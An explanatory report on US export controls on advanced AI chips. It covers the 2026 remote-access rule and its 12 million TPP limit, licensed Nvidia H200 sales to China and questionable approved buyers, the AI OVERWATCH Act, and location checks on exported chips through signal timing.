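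Large Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of data centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. That figure does not show how many advanced chips they use, because data centres also house ordinary servers. But The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips, although their economies rank far lower by size.

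Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* describes New York Times reporting on a Malaysian data centre, due to open in 2027, that would hold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers for a Chinese technology company.

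Renting let these companies avoid the smugglers' mark-up. It also kept the hardware where American officials could ask to inspect it, which is the best argument for tolerating rentals. But a customer can download a finished model to China, and neither an inspection nor a later ban on the data centre would recover it.

### The 12 million limit

The new control is section 744.24 of the EAR, in force since 19 November 2026. BIS stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

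A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to chips with a combined TPP of more than 12 million. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, in practice mostly Chinese companies. No licence exceptions apply. BIS will consider applications case by case but, according to Legal 500, has not explained what factors it will weigh.

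An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758. A Chinese company can therefore rent 757 H100s without exceeding the limit, but not 758. Newer chips reach it sooner:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 86 |
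| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

At 54,000 TPP each, the 17,544 chips that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 would total 79 times the limit. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model would also exceed it, at about 32 million TPP.

But the limit applies to the capacity a customer can use, regardless of how long the customer uses it. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. A customer with 757 H100s could reach that total in about five months, so a company could still train a model of that size without triggering section 744.24. The limit is a serious obstacle for developers of the largest current models, who need far more computation.

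An operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. The rule counts capacity at "linked data centres" together if the sites are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. According to Morrison Foerster, digital links are enough. A customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators. This would work fairly well for running finished models, because separate sites can serve separate users. To train one large model across the sites, the customer would have to connect them, and they might then count as linked.

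It is less clear whether an operator must add up the capacity of unrelated Chinese customers. WilmerHale describes the calculation as covering the access that companies subject to the rule receive at a data centre, which suggests a single total. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track capacity for each customer group, which suggests separate totals. A data centre with ten medium-sized Chinese customers could be well over the limit if their capacity is combined, but well under it if each customer is counted separately.

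### Indirect customers, later changes and exemptions

The rule also covers service through intermediaries. According to the preamble, as quoted by Holland & Knight, a licence can be necessary if a non-Chinese customer uses the data centre to train models for a Chinese company, takes part in such training or provides models to a Chinese company. Taken literally, the last condition could cover a data centre that rents 800 H100s to a French software firm because the firm sells a translation model to a Chinese carmaker, even if the carmaker is a tiny part of the firm's business.

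A data centre may take on Chinese customers only after it has bought its chips. BIS treats the start of large-scale service to a Chinese company as a transfer within the country, although the chips do not move. The owner or operator must then get a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement.

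Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. They must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it, so an operator with a good case could miss the deadline if BIS is slow. In the rule, BIS threatens those without a licence with "future export restrictions" but does not specify what these would be.

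The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, services or content, as online shops and social media do. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The data centre may provide the computing power only for this purpose, the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and systems that generate new text, images or other content do not qualify. The same chips can rank videos and train a language model, so an operator will need some way to check what its customer is running. Katten also found that the preamble contradicts the exemption, because it allows operators serving recommender systems to continue for only 90 days before they need a licence. The firm advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

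Section 744.24 does not cover data centres in the United States. Chips installed there have not left the country, so there is no export that could require a licence. A Chinese company that can no longer rent computing power in Johor may therefore still be able to rent it in Virginia. This is odd for a rule about access to computing power, though American authorities can at least investigate a data centre in Virginia directly.

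### The customer records

A supplier must be able to give BIS evidence of the data centre's customer checks. Those checks must establish whether anyone in China, Macau or another D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the customers. A careful supplier will probably ask who the large customers and their ultimate parents are, how many chips each customer can use, and how the operator verified the answers.

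The presumption of knowledge applies if the data centre refuses to provide the information or does not have it. A supplier that cannot resolve the doubt, for example with evidence from an independent auditor, must get a licence or give up the sale. An honest operator may have good reasons to refuse, since its customer list is commercially sensitive and the supplier may also sell to its competitors.

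The checks must cover ownership and control, whereas the licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Suppose a Chinese investor owns 30 per cent of a Singaporean firm and can appoint its directors. If the firm's headquarters and ultimate parent are in Singapore, the licence requirement might not apply, even though the checks would reveal the investor. Holland & Knight think BIS may be stretching the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control. A supplier that finds such an investor would be wise to apply for a licence, because it could lose much more than a single order.

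Records of this kind would have been useful in Megaspeed's case, because a list of its customers would have shown that Alibaba was one of them. A search for Megaspeed's owner led to Singapore, and Nvidia said in 2025 that the company had no Chinese shareholders. Nvidia knew about Alibaba from its review in 2023, but it had little reason to think that renting chips to a Chinese company required a licence.

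### One sale under the rule

Suppose an American server maker wants to sell 128 servers, each with eight H200s, to a Japanese-owned data centre in Osaka.

1. The 1,024 chips come to 16.2 million TPP. This is over 12 million, but only the part that Chinese companies can use counts.
2. Japan is not one of the countries for which every advanced chip needs a licence, and the buyer has no Chinese parent. The server maker therefore has to check only how the data centre will use the chips.
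3. The operator's records show one relevant customer, a games company in Singapore whose parent is in Shenzhen. It rents 400 of the 1,200 H100s at the operator's Tokyo site and plans to rent 256 of the new chips in Osaka.
4. The two sites share workloads, so they are linked. The games company will have 656 chips, or about 10.4 million TPP. The server maker needs no licence. It keeps the records and gives the operator the required warning.
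5. A year later the games company asks for another 128 chips, which would bring it to 784 chips and about 12.4 million TPP. The operator must get a licence before providing them.

If the operator had refused to disclose its customers in step 3, the server maker could not have relied on the games company staying below the limit. It would have had to presume a forbidden use, even if the operator had no Chinese customers.

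### The five countries

If the data centre were in Johor, the server maker would need a licence for even one H200, whoever rented it, because the November rule added Malaysia, along with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. National Law Review reports that when BIS reviews applications, it will weigh the effect on American security, the quality of the country's own export controls and its cooperation with BIS. Most shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve them, and some listed companies need none.

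In the five countries, recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the licence requirement. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one and wait. The exemption does not cover section 744.24, so the American company still needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer.

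The exporter must report each exempt sale to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report must name the parties, their ultimate parents and any further users, and give the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports will let BIS see unusual growth in a company's purchases within weeks. But National Law Review's list of required details does not include serial numbers, so the reports alone will not connect a chip found in Shanghai to the supplier's original sale.

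BIS also warns that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. In July 2025, Malaysia pressed Washington over an earlier draft plan to control chips for Malaysia and Thailand, and helped to stop it.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said after the rule appeared that his country does not enforce American export controls, but does not want companies to use Singapore to get around them. Its investigation of Megaspeed concerns possible breaches of Singaporean law, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*. Singapore repeatedly asked the United States for help with the case, including information from Super Micro, and said in November 2026 that it had received only "limited information or assistance". If BIS judges countries by how well they cooperate,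 it will need to answer such requests.

China's foreign ministry responded to the Megaspeed investigation by accusing the United States of abusing export controls and interfering in China's trade with other countries, according to UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore’s Megaspeed*.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 but nobody enforced. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes it as a global rationing system. Close American allies would have had almost unrestricted access to advanced chips, while China and other countries under an arms embargo would have had none. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, would each have had a national cap on computing power, with larger allowances for approved data centre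 operators.

Companies would have had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, after lobbying by Nvidia and protests from foreign governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The administration had no replacement ready, and for the next 18 months companies could ship chips to most of Southeast Asia without a licence. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imported its 17,544 Blackwell chips during this period.

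The announcement also caused confusion about older law. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent to a different section of the EAR, and exporters asked whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still enforced it. BIS did not answer until 31 May 2026, when it confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it did. It added that genuine data centre operators could keep using their chips "until further notice".

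The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s, which is more than twice the new limit. But it would have counted chips for any purpose, so a Polish operator with only European customers could have reached Poland's cap. Under the November rule, that operator can buy as many chips as it likes if it can show who its customers are. BIS also dropped the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on the weights of advanced models, the numbers that make up a trained model.

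### Can BIS regulate a rental?

BIS says it already controlled some rentals before November 2026. Since 2023 the EAR have required a licence for advanced chips sent abroad "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS states that this phrase has always covered chips exported on behalf of such a company, including when the company remotely uses more than 50 per cent of a data centre's total computing power.

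This reading applies to data centres of any size. If a data centre has 100 H100s and rents 60 to a Chinese company, those 60 chips total less than 1 million TPP, far below the limit in section 744.24. But the Chinese company has 60 per cent of the capacity, so a supplier that knew of the arrangement would have needed a licence. BIS advises companies in this position to report themselves. If Alibaba rented more than half of a Megaspeed data centre, suppliers that knew this could face penalties for sales they thought were legal.

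Morrison Foerster calls the claims by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about past arrangements "contestable", and the wording from 2023 supports that view. BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud or data server provider located outside China, which describes a company that operates the data centre, not one that rents time in somebody else's. In its guidance of May 2026, BIS explained the same requirement without mentioning rentals. BIS can answer that an example does not limit a rule and that "for" is broader than "to". But companies had an official opinion that rented computing capacity was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and American courts are reluctant to uphold a penalty if the agency did not give fair notice of what the law required.

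BIS's authority over future shipments is more certain than its authority over operators that already have the chips. Section 744.24 attaches the licence requirement to the export of a chip and makes it depend on the chip's use, as older rules do for missile programmes. For chips already abroad, it helps BIS that the EAR define a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer, but a court might ask whether a chip's use changes when the operator does the same calculations for a different customer. WilmerHale add that BIS has not identified which existing prohibition the licences due within 90 days are supposed to lift.

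The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would settle much of this by expressly allowing BIS to restrict remote access to controlled technology. The bill has some support from both parties, but it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. BIS argued for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power. Opponents of the November rule can cite this against it, though agencies also support bills that merely confirm powers they believe they have.

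A foreign data centre operator may not want to wait for a court to decide whether BIS can regulate the rental itself. Even if it cannot, BIS can refuse a licence for the operator's next shipment of chips or put the operator on the Entity List.

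## Licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China

Since January 2026, Chinese companies have had a legal alternative to smuggled or rented chips. The US government can license Nvidia to sell them the H200, and AMD to sell them the comparable MI325X. BIS learns who the buyer is before the chips ship, and the seller vouches for the buyer in writing.

### From presumed refusal to case-by-case review

BIS could already license H200 sales to China, but it reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, so officials refused unless the applicant gave them a strong reason not to. It now reviews applications case by case, with no presumption either way. President Trump announced the change on 8 December 2025, and BIS put it into effect on 15 January 2026. The presumption of denial still applies to applicants who neither supply the required certifications nor commit to supplying them before export.

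The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that reexports, exports from other countries and transfers within China remain under the presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore has little chance of a licence to send an H200 straight from Taiwan, where TSMC makes it, to Shanghai. BIS doesn't explain this limit, but two other requirements depend on it. A laboratory must test the chips in the United States, and the government collects a 25 per cent charge when they enter the country.

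The limit makes it easier for a Chinese company such as Alibaba to get H200s for a data centre in China than for its own data centre in Malaysia, even though American officials would probably find it easier to inspect them in Malaysia. The limit also discourages resale, at least on paper, because a licensed buyer that wants to pass its chips to another Chinese company needs a new licence, which BIS would refuse by default.

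### What the applicant certifies

The Bureau of Industry and Security promises to routinely confirm the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but it does not name any. The right-hand column below lists evidence it could use.

| What the applicant must certify or supply | How BIS could check it |
|---|---|
| The chip's specifications, with an explanation of any change since launch | An independent American laboratory's tests of samples from every shipment |
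| Exports to China of no more than half the volume delivered to American users | Customs filings, compared with sales and delivery records |
| No delay to American orders and no diversion of foundry capacity | Order books, delivery dates and TSMC's production plans |
| No military or blacklisted user, on site or over the internet | Ownership records, intelligence and customer contracts |
| The buyer's customer checks, and a list of its remote users from China and seven other places | Login records, invoices and trial orders |
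| The buyer's physical security | Site visits |

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify it at any time. These rules guard well against a misleading data sheet, but nobody seriously doubted the H200's performance, and a test in the United States cannot show what the buyer will do with the chip.

BIS can check the volume limit with simple arithmetic. If American users had received 1 million H200s by the date of the application, Nvidia could export up to 500,000 to China. The regulation measures both quantities in TPP, but counting chips gives the same ratio when they are all the same model.

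The promise about foundry capacity is much harder to check. TSMC makes H200s and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips on closely related processes, so it could probably have used some of the H200 capacity to make Blackwell chips. Production plans can show what TSMC made, but not what it would have made for American customers if Nvidia had sold nothing to China.

The exporter has to rely on the buyer's staff in China to identify remote users, because the staff know who logs in. A large cloud company gains and loses customers every day, so its list of remote users will soon be out of date unless it keeps the chips for itself or a few named clients. American officials also need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a data centre in China.

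A buyer that rents out computing power must also agree not to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips, without BIS's permission, to users not disclosed in the licence application. Alibaba rents out computing power and publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, this condition would stop it from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s. BIS could easily find the published model, but it would have to prove which chips Alibaba used to train it.

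BIS expected the policy to add 100 license applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or about 17 minutes per application. That is too little time to investigate a Chinese cloud company's customers, let alone TSMC's production plans.

### How the government collects 25 per cent

The government collects the charge as an import tariff, although Trump presented it as the government's share of the sales. The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays 25 per cent of their customs value, or $5,000 on a $20,000 chip. After the laboratory tests the chips, the exporter ships them to China under the licence.

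JD Supra connects the charge with an action under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. According to Morgan Lewis, the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the licensing policy. The government probably chose an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Under US customs law, importers can often reclaim duties on goods they re-export, so the government must withhold that refund to keep the money.

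CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* gives the government's share as 15 per cent, but that was the figure Trump announced for the H20 in August 2025.

The detour's one benefit for enforcement is that officials can compare the number of chips that entered the country for this purpose with the number that left for China. But the charge gives the government a financial interest in approving sales it is supposed to review for security risks.

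### What BIS approved

Licence applications are normally confidential. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a congressional committee can publish them if it decides that withholding them is "contrary to the national interest" (Mondaq, *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*). Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used this power on 19 November 2026.

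Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026). *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that 879,868 were approved between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the request. Under the volume limit, companies could have delivered all 3.4 million only if American users had received at least 6.8 million chips of the same models.

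Tencent and ByteDance could each buy about 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD. The ride-hailing company DiDi had approval for 99,780, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000.

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD account for 31 per cent of the approved chips. All four are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and Chris McGuire, a former White House official, found their share "astonishing", according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. But only Tencent, with 17 per cent, was on the list when BIS approved the sales. The Pentagon added the other three in June 2026, as *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, points out. The Pentagon's list is also separate from the Entity List, and being on it does not by itself make a sale unlawful.

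RedState also quotes the committee's finding that Nvidia and AMD described the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. If applicants give every buyer the same rating, the rating cannot help officials decide which buyers to examine more closely.

### What reached China

The records list the approved orders as "not shipped". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, about 2 per cent of its revenue. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this figure covers the whole Hopper generation, not just the H200.

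In the Texas smuggling case, Lenovo charged about $22,500 per H100. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 107,000 chips, or 12 per cent of the number BIS had approved by May. This is only a rough estimate of deliveries, because Nvidia may have charged a different price for the H200, and the approvals also include AMD's chips.

The main obstacle after approval seems to have been the Chinese government. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, cites two people who said about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Reuters also cited a report by The Information that Chinese officials had told companies in July they could get limited quantities for training models. Total approvals might stay below 200,000, and officials wanted companies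 to favour Chinese processors for running finished models.

The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $22,500 each, those chips would be worth $13.5 billion, more than five times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Both figures could be right if Nvidia still owned most of the chips, but Reuters' sources may also have overstated the number. Even a much smaller stockpile would be a diversion risk, because smugglers have already used Hong Kong as a route and a server maker cannot tell who will eventually use a chip in storage.

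On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*. Beijing's restrictions and the scandal over Jensen Huang are plausible explanations. Her statement covered only Nvidia, so we cannot infer from it whether AMD will use its licences.

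Chinese companies still want other Nvidia products. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export limits. At list price, the orders were worth more than $35 billion, over 14 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the latest quarter.

### The empty offices

New York Times reporters visited some of the companies that BIS had cleared. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) describes their investigation of New Matrix, a 17-month-old company approved to build H200s into servers. Its listed address was an unfinished, empty unit in a Beijing industrial park, and the property managers had no record of the company.

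BIS approved New Matrix before the company moved its registration to that unit in the autumn, so officials could not have discovered the empty office during their review. But the earlier address was also a warning sign, because thousands of other companies had registered at the same compound. Two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm on the Entity List. Two analysts told the Times that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road.

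The Times had reported in September on Maginfra, another new company with approval to assemble H200 servers. Its office also seemed deserted. Analysts believed it was an offshoot of Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List, and the two companies share staff and patents. An empty registered office does not prove that a company is fake, because the work may be done elsewhere. But a company that assembles servers must have a workshop, and BIS could have asked to see it.

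Two approved buyers had military connections through other companies. Several executives of Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology are relatives of the founder of Range Intelligent Computing, which provides cloud services to a provincial defence bureau's satellite programme. Shanghai Jiatang grew out of Datang Telecom, a state-owned supplier to the Chinese military. These links are good reasons to ask for more than a written promise, although they do not show that either company would let the military use its H200s.

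Nvidia also applied in April 2026 to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service in Hong Kong. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, Alice Huang's former company, ten months earlier. RedState, citing the Times and the research firm Strider Technologies, reports that Huang's sister owns a large stake in New Century's parent company and that Huang's presumed husband is the parent's executive director. The application makes Nvidia's internal checks look weak, even though applying does not mean the sale was approved.

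According to United Daily News' account of the investigation, *美准中企經手輝達晶片* (2026), BIS cleared about 24 companies to buy or handle H200s. BIS told the Times that it carefully reviews every application for security risks, and pointed to $324 million in fines and more than 90 new enforcement staff.

Suspending the affiliates rule may have made these approvals easier, because the Entity List does not currently cover a company automatically when its owner is listed. But BIS could still have refused them. It can weigh any connection in a case-by-case review, and its guidance treats managers shared with a listed company as a red flag. The bigger danger is that Nvidia treats a licence as proof that the government has checked the buyer, while BIS relies on what Nvidia and the buyer have certified.

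### The university that bought two chips

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches military aircraft and missiles, has been on the Entity List since 2001. Its management school bought two H200s from a Chinese reseller for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000), according to an October 2026 procurement record described in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, a Reuters report published by The Straits Times.

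Mahadik, writing in The Indian Express, attributes a very different figure of at least $7.5 billion to Reuters. At the price the university paid, that would buy about 122,000 chips, more than BIS had approved for Alibaba. Mahadik's next paragraph gives the same $7.5 billion for Nvidia chips that Megaspeed allegedly helped ship to Chinese companies, so the number was probably copied from one case to the other by mistake. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) lists the two chips at 437,350 yuan each, which supports the smaller figure.

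The purchase does not show that a licensed chip leaked. The January policy did not relax the restrictions on the university, and the records contain little about where the chips came from. Reuters had found H200s on China's grey market before BIS issued the new policy, according to NDTV's *Explained* (2025).

The university's rental contracts may be more important. In January 2026 its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, each for access to a server with eight H200s, at about 441,000 yuan apiece, roughly the price of buying one H200. Licensed deliveries had not begun, so these servers must have used chips from another source. But the contracts show how a blacklisted institution could also use licensed chips if a cloud company left it off the list of remote users.

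### Is a licensed sale better than a ban?

Supporters of licensed sales argue that they bring in revenue for American companies and the government. The amounts so far are modest. Even if the 25 per cent tariff had applied to all $2.4 billion of Hopper sales, it would have raised only $600 million.

Huang argues that the sales keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology, and Kessler said they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". But the Chinese government seems to have anticipated this. If it allows H200s mainly for training and steers companies toward domestic chips for everything else, China gets help where its own chips are weakest while its chip makers keep most of their market.

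The best argument for licences is that BIS knows who is buying the chips. Unlike a smuggler's customer, a licensed buyer has to give its name, describe its security and disclose its remote users, and it risks losing future supplies if it breaks its promises. But this helps much less if licensed chips add to smuggled ones instead of replacing them. By late October, sellers in China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Licensed deliveries had evidently not satisfied demand, so they offer little evidence that legal sales can drive smugglers out of business.

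Opponents fear that the chips will help the Chinese military. In August 2025 a medical university of the Chinese air force sought eight H200s for a language model project. Refusing licences would not necessarily stop such small purchases, because resellers can supply them. Large licensed orders matter more because they could equip the data centres needed to train the most capable models.

The 879,868 approved chips would have a combined TPP of at least 13.9 billion. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to published figures, so the approved chips' combined TPP is roughly 1.5 times that of the 750,000 processors Huawei could have built from 2 million TSMC dies. Approvals on this scale could undo much of what the controls on Chinese chip production achieve, unless BIS can show that the buyers keep their promises. BIS currently has much stronger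 evidence about what the chips are than about who uses them, which is a good reason to approve fewer chips and inspect the first deliveries before allowing more.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025 to give Congress a role like the one it has in arms sales. The draft covered sales to adversaries of chips at least as capable as the H20, including the H200 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval*, 2025). The Commerce Department would have to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). Congress could block a licence during that time by enacting a joint resolution.

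The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, over the objections of David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the committee's version has two performance thresholds. Chips above the lower one would need a licence, and the government could not license exports of chips above the higher one to countries of concern.

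The bill is not yet law, and both houses still have to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed from lawmakers to include it, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measure will probably become law.

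The power to block a licence would be limited, because the president can veto a joint resolution and Congress needs two thirds of both houses to override him. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. Early notice may therefore be more useful than the vote. Lawmakers could ask about a company like New Matrix before BIS approved it, whereas the public saw the 2026 licensing records only six months after the last approval they covered.

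## Checking where a chip is

The defence bill due to carry the AI OVERWATCH Act will probably also contain the Chip Security Act. That act would make the Commerce Department require a way to confirm that exported AI chips have not ended up in China or another forbidden country. The general export rules do not require a chip maker to know where its chips are after delivery, but Nvidia has begun to demand this information from some foreign customers.

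A location check gives BIS only part of what it wants to know. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, separates three kinds of verification: where the chips are, who acquires or uses them, and for what purpose. A chip can be in the right building in Johor while a company in Shenzhen uses it over the internet.

### Inspections, declarations and software

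An inspector who reads the serial numbers on the boards and sees the servers running has strong evidence that the chips are there, at least for that day. But inspections are slow. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers and an inspector needs two minutes for each server. A full count would take about 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks.

Sampling makes this manageable. If a tenth of the servers are missing and the inspector checks 20 at random from the inventory, the chance that all 20 are present is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. But the inspector must choose the servers and check their identities, because a simple count would not catch replicas like those in the Super Micro case.

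Declarations by the owner cost almost nothing. They are worth most when they come from a company that runs its own data centres and that American courts can punish, such as a large American cloud provider. A declaration from a shell company with no assets is worth very little.

Data centre operators use inventory software to keep a continuous record of which chips they have, how hot they are running and how busy they are. According to Reuters, Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips and others across its data centres. Such records would be less reliable for catching smugglers than for Google's internal monitoring, because a smuggler would want to deceive the manufacturer and would control the machines on which the software runs.

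AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues against using satellite positioning because the signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre and are not secure enough against forgery. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another idea, in which systems at one site regularly confirm that they are still together. This would reveal the theft of a few servers, but would be less useful against a buyer who diverts a whole order.

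### How signal timing works

Signal timing relies on the fact that no message can travel faster than light. A check has four steps.

1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number it has not used before, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key tied to its identity and sends the result back. Because the number is new, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
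3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows which chip replied.
4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

Each modern AI chip already contains the necessary key, a unique one that it can use to prove its identity (*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). Engineers call this process attestation.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so only half the measured time counts:

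maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means that the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km if the signal travelled through optical fibre. Radio signals are faster, at about 300,000 km a second, so a regulator who wanted a limit that holds for every kind of connection would have to allow 1,500 km.

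The true distance is nearly always much shorter than the measured time suggests, because that time includes the chip's work on the signature and every delay on the network, and cables rarely follow a straight line. These effects can only make the chip look farther away than it is. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai needs at least 38 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore by fibre, whatever its owner does to the software.

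A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, provided its key is still secret. A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away or that the network is busy. If there is no reply, the server may have been smuggled or switched off for repairs.

### Narrowing the area

One landmark places the chip within a circle on the map, and a second narrows the area. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from the chip in 4 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 400 km. Another in Penang, about 600 km to the north-west, also gets a reply in 4 milliseconds. The chip must be where the two circles overlap, an area 200 km wide and about 530 km long, or about a seventh of either circle. A third landmark to one side would shorten the overlap.

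Now suppose a congested network adds 6 milliseconds to both replies. The circles grow to a radius of 1,000 km, and the chip could be almost anywhere in the region. The check still rules out China, because even Hainan Island, in the far south, is more than 1,900 km from Singapore.

Taiwan is a harder case because Taipei is only about 250 km from the Chinese city of Fuzhou. A landmark in Taipei must receive a chip's reply within 2.5 milliseconds to rule out Fuzhou. A few milliseconds of delay hardly matter for a chip in Singapore, but in Taipei they would leave an honest owner unable to show that the chip was still in Taiwan. Landmarks there would have to be very close to the data centres and well connected to them.

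*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists indirect routes and congestion among the main technical problems. It suggests using data about the network to supplement timing. AI Frontiers estimates that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide.

### Tests and prototypes

Researchers tested signal timing on ordinary internet servers before anyone proposed it for export controls. In 2022 research led by Katharina Kohls, the median error was under 100 km. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always to tell which side of a nearby border a chip is on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates timing as highly feasible within two to four years, but with relatively low precision.

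By September 2025 developers had also demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The H100 was not designed for location checks. If existing chips can take part after a software update, a regulator does not have to wait for new hardware. But demonstrating the method with a willing owner is much easier than checking a chip whose owner wants the check to fail.

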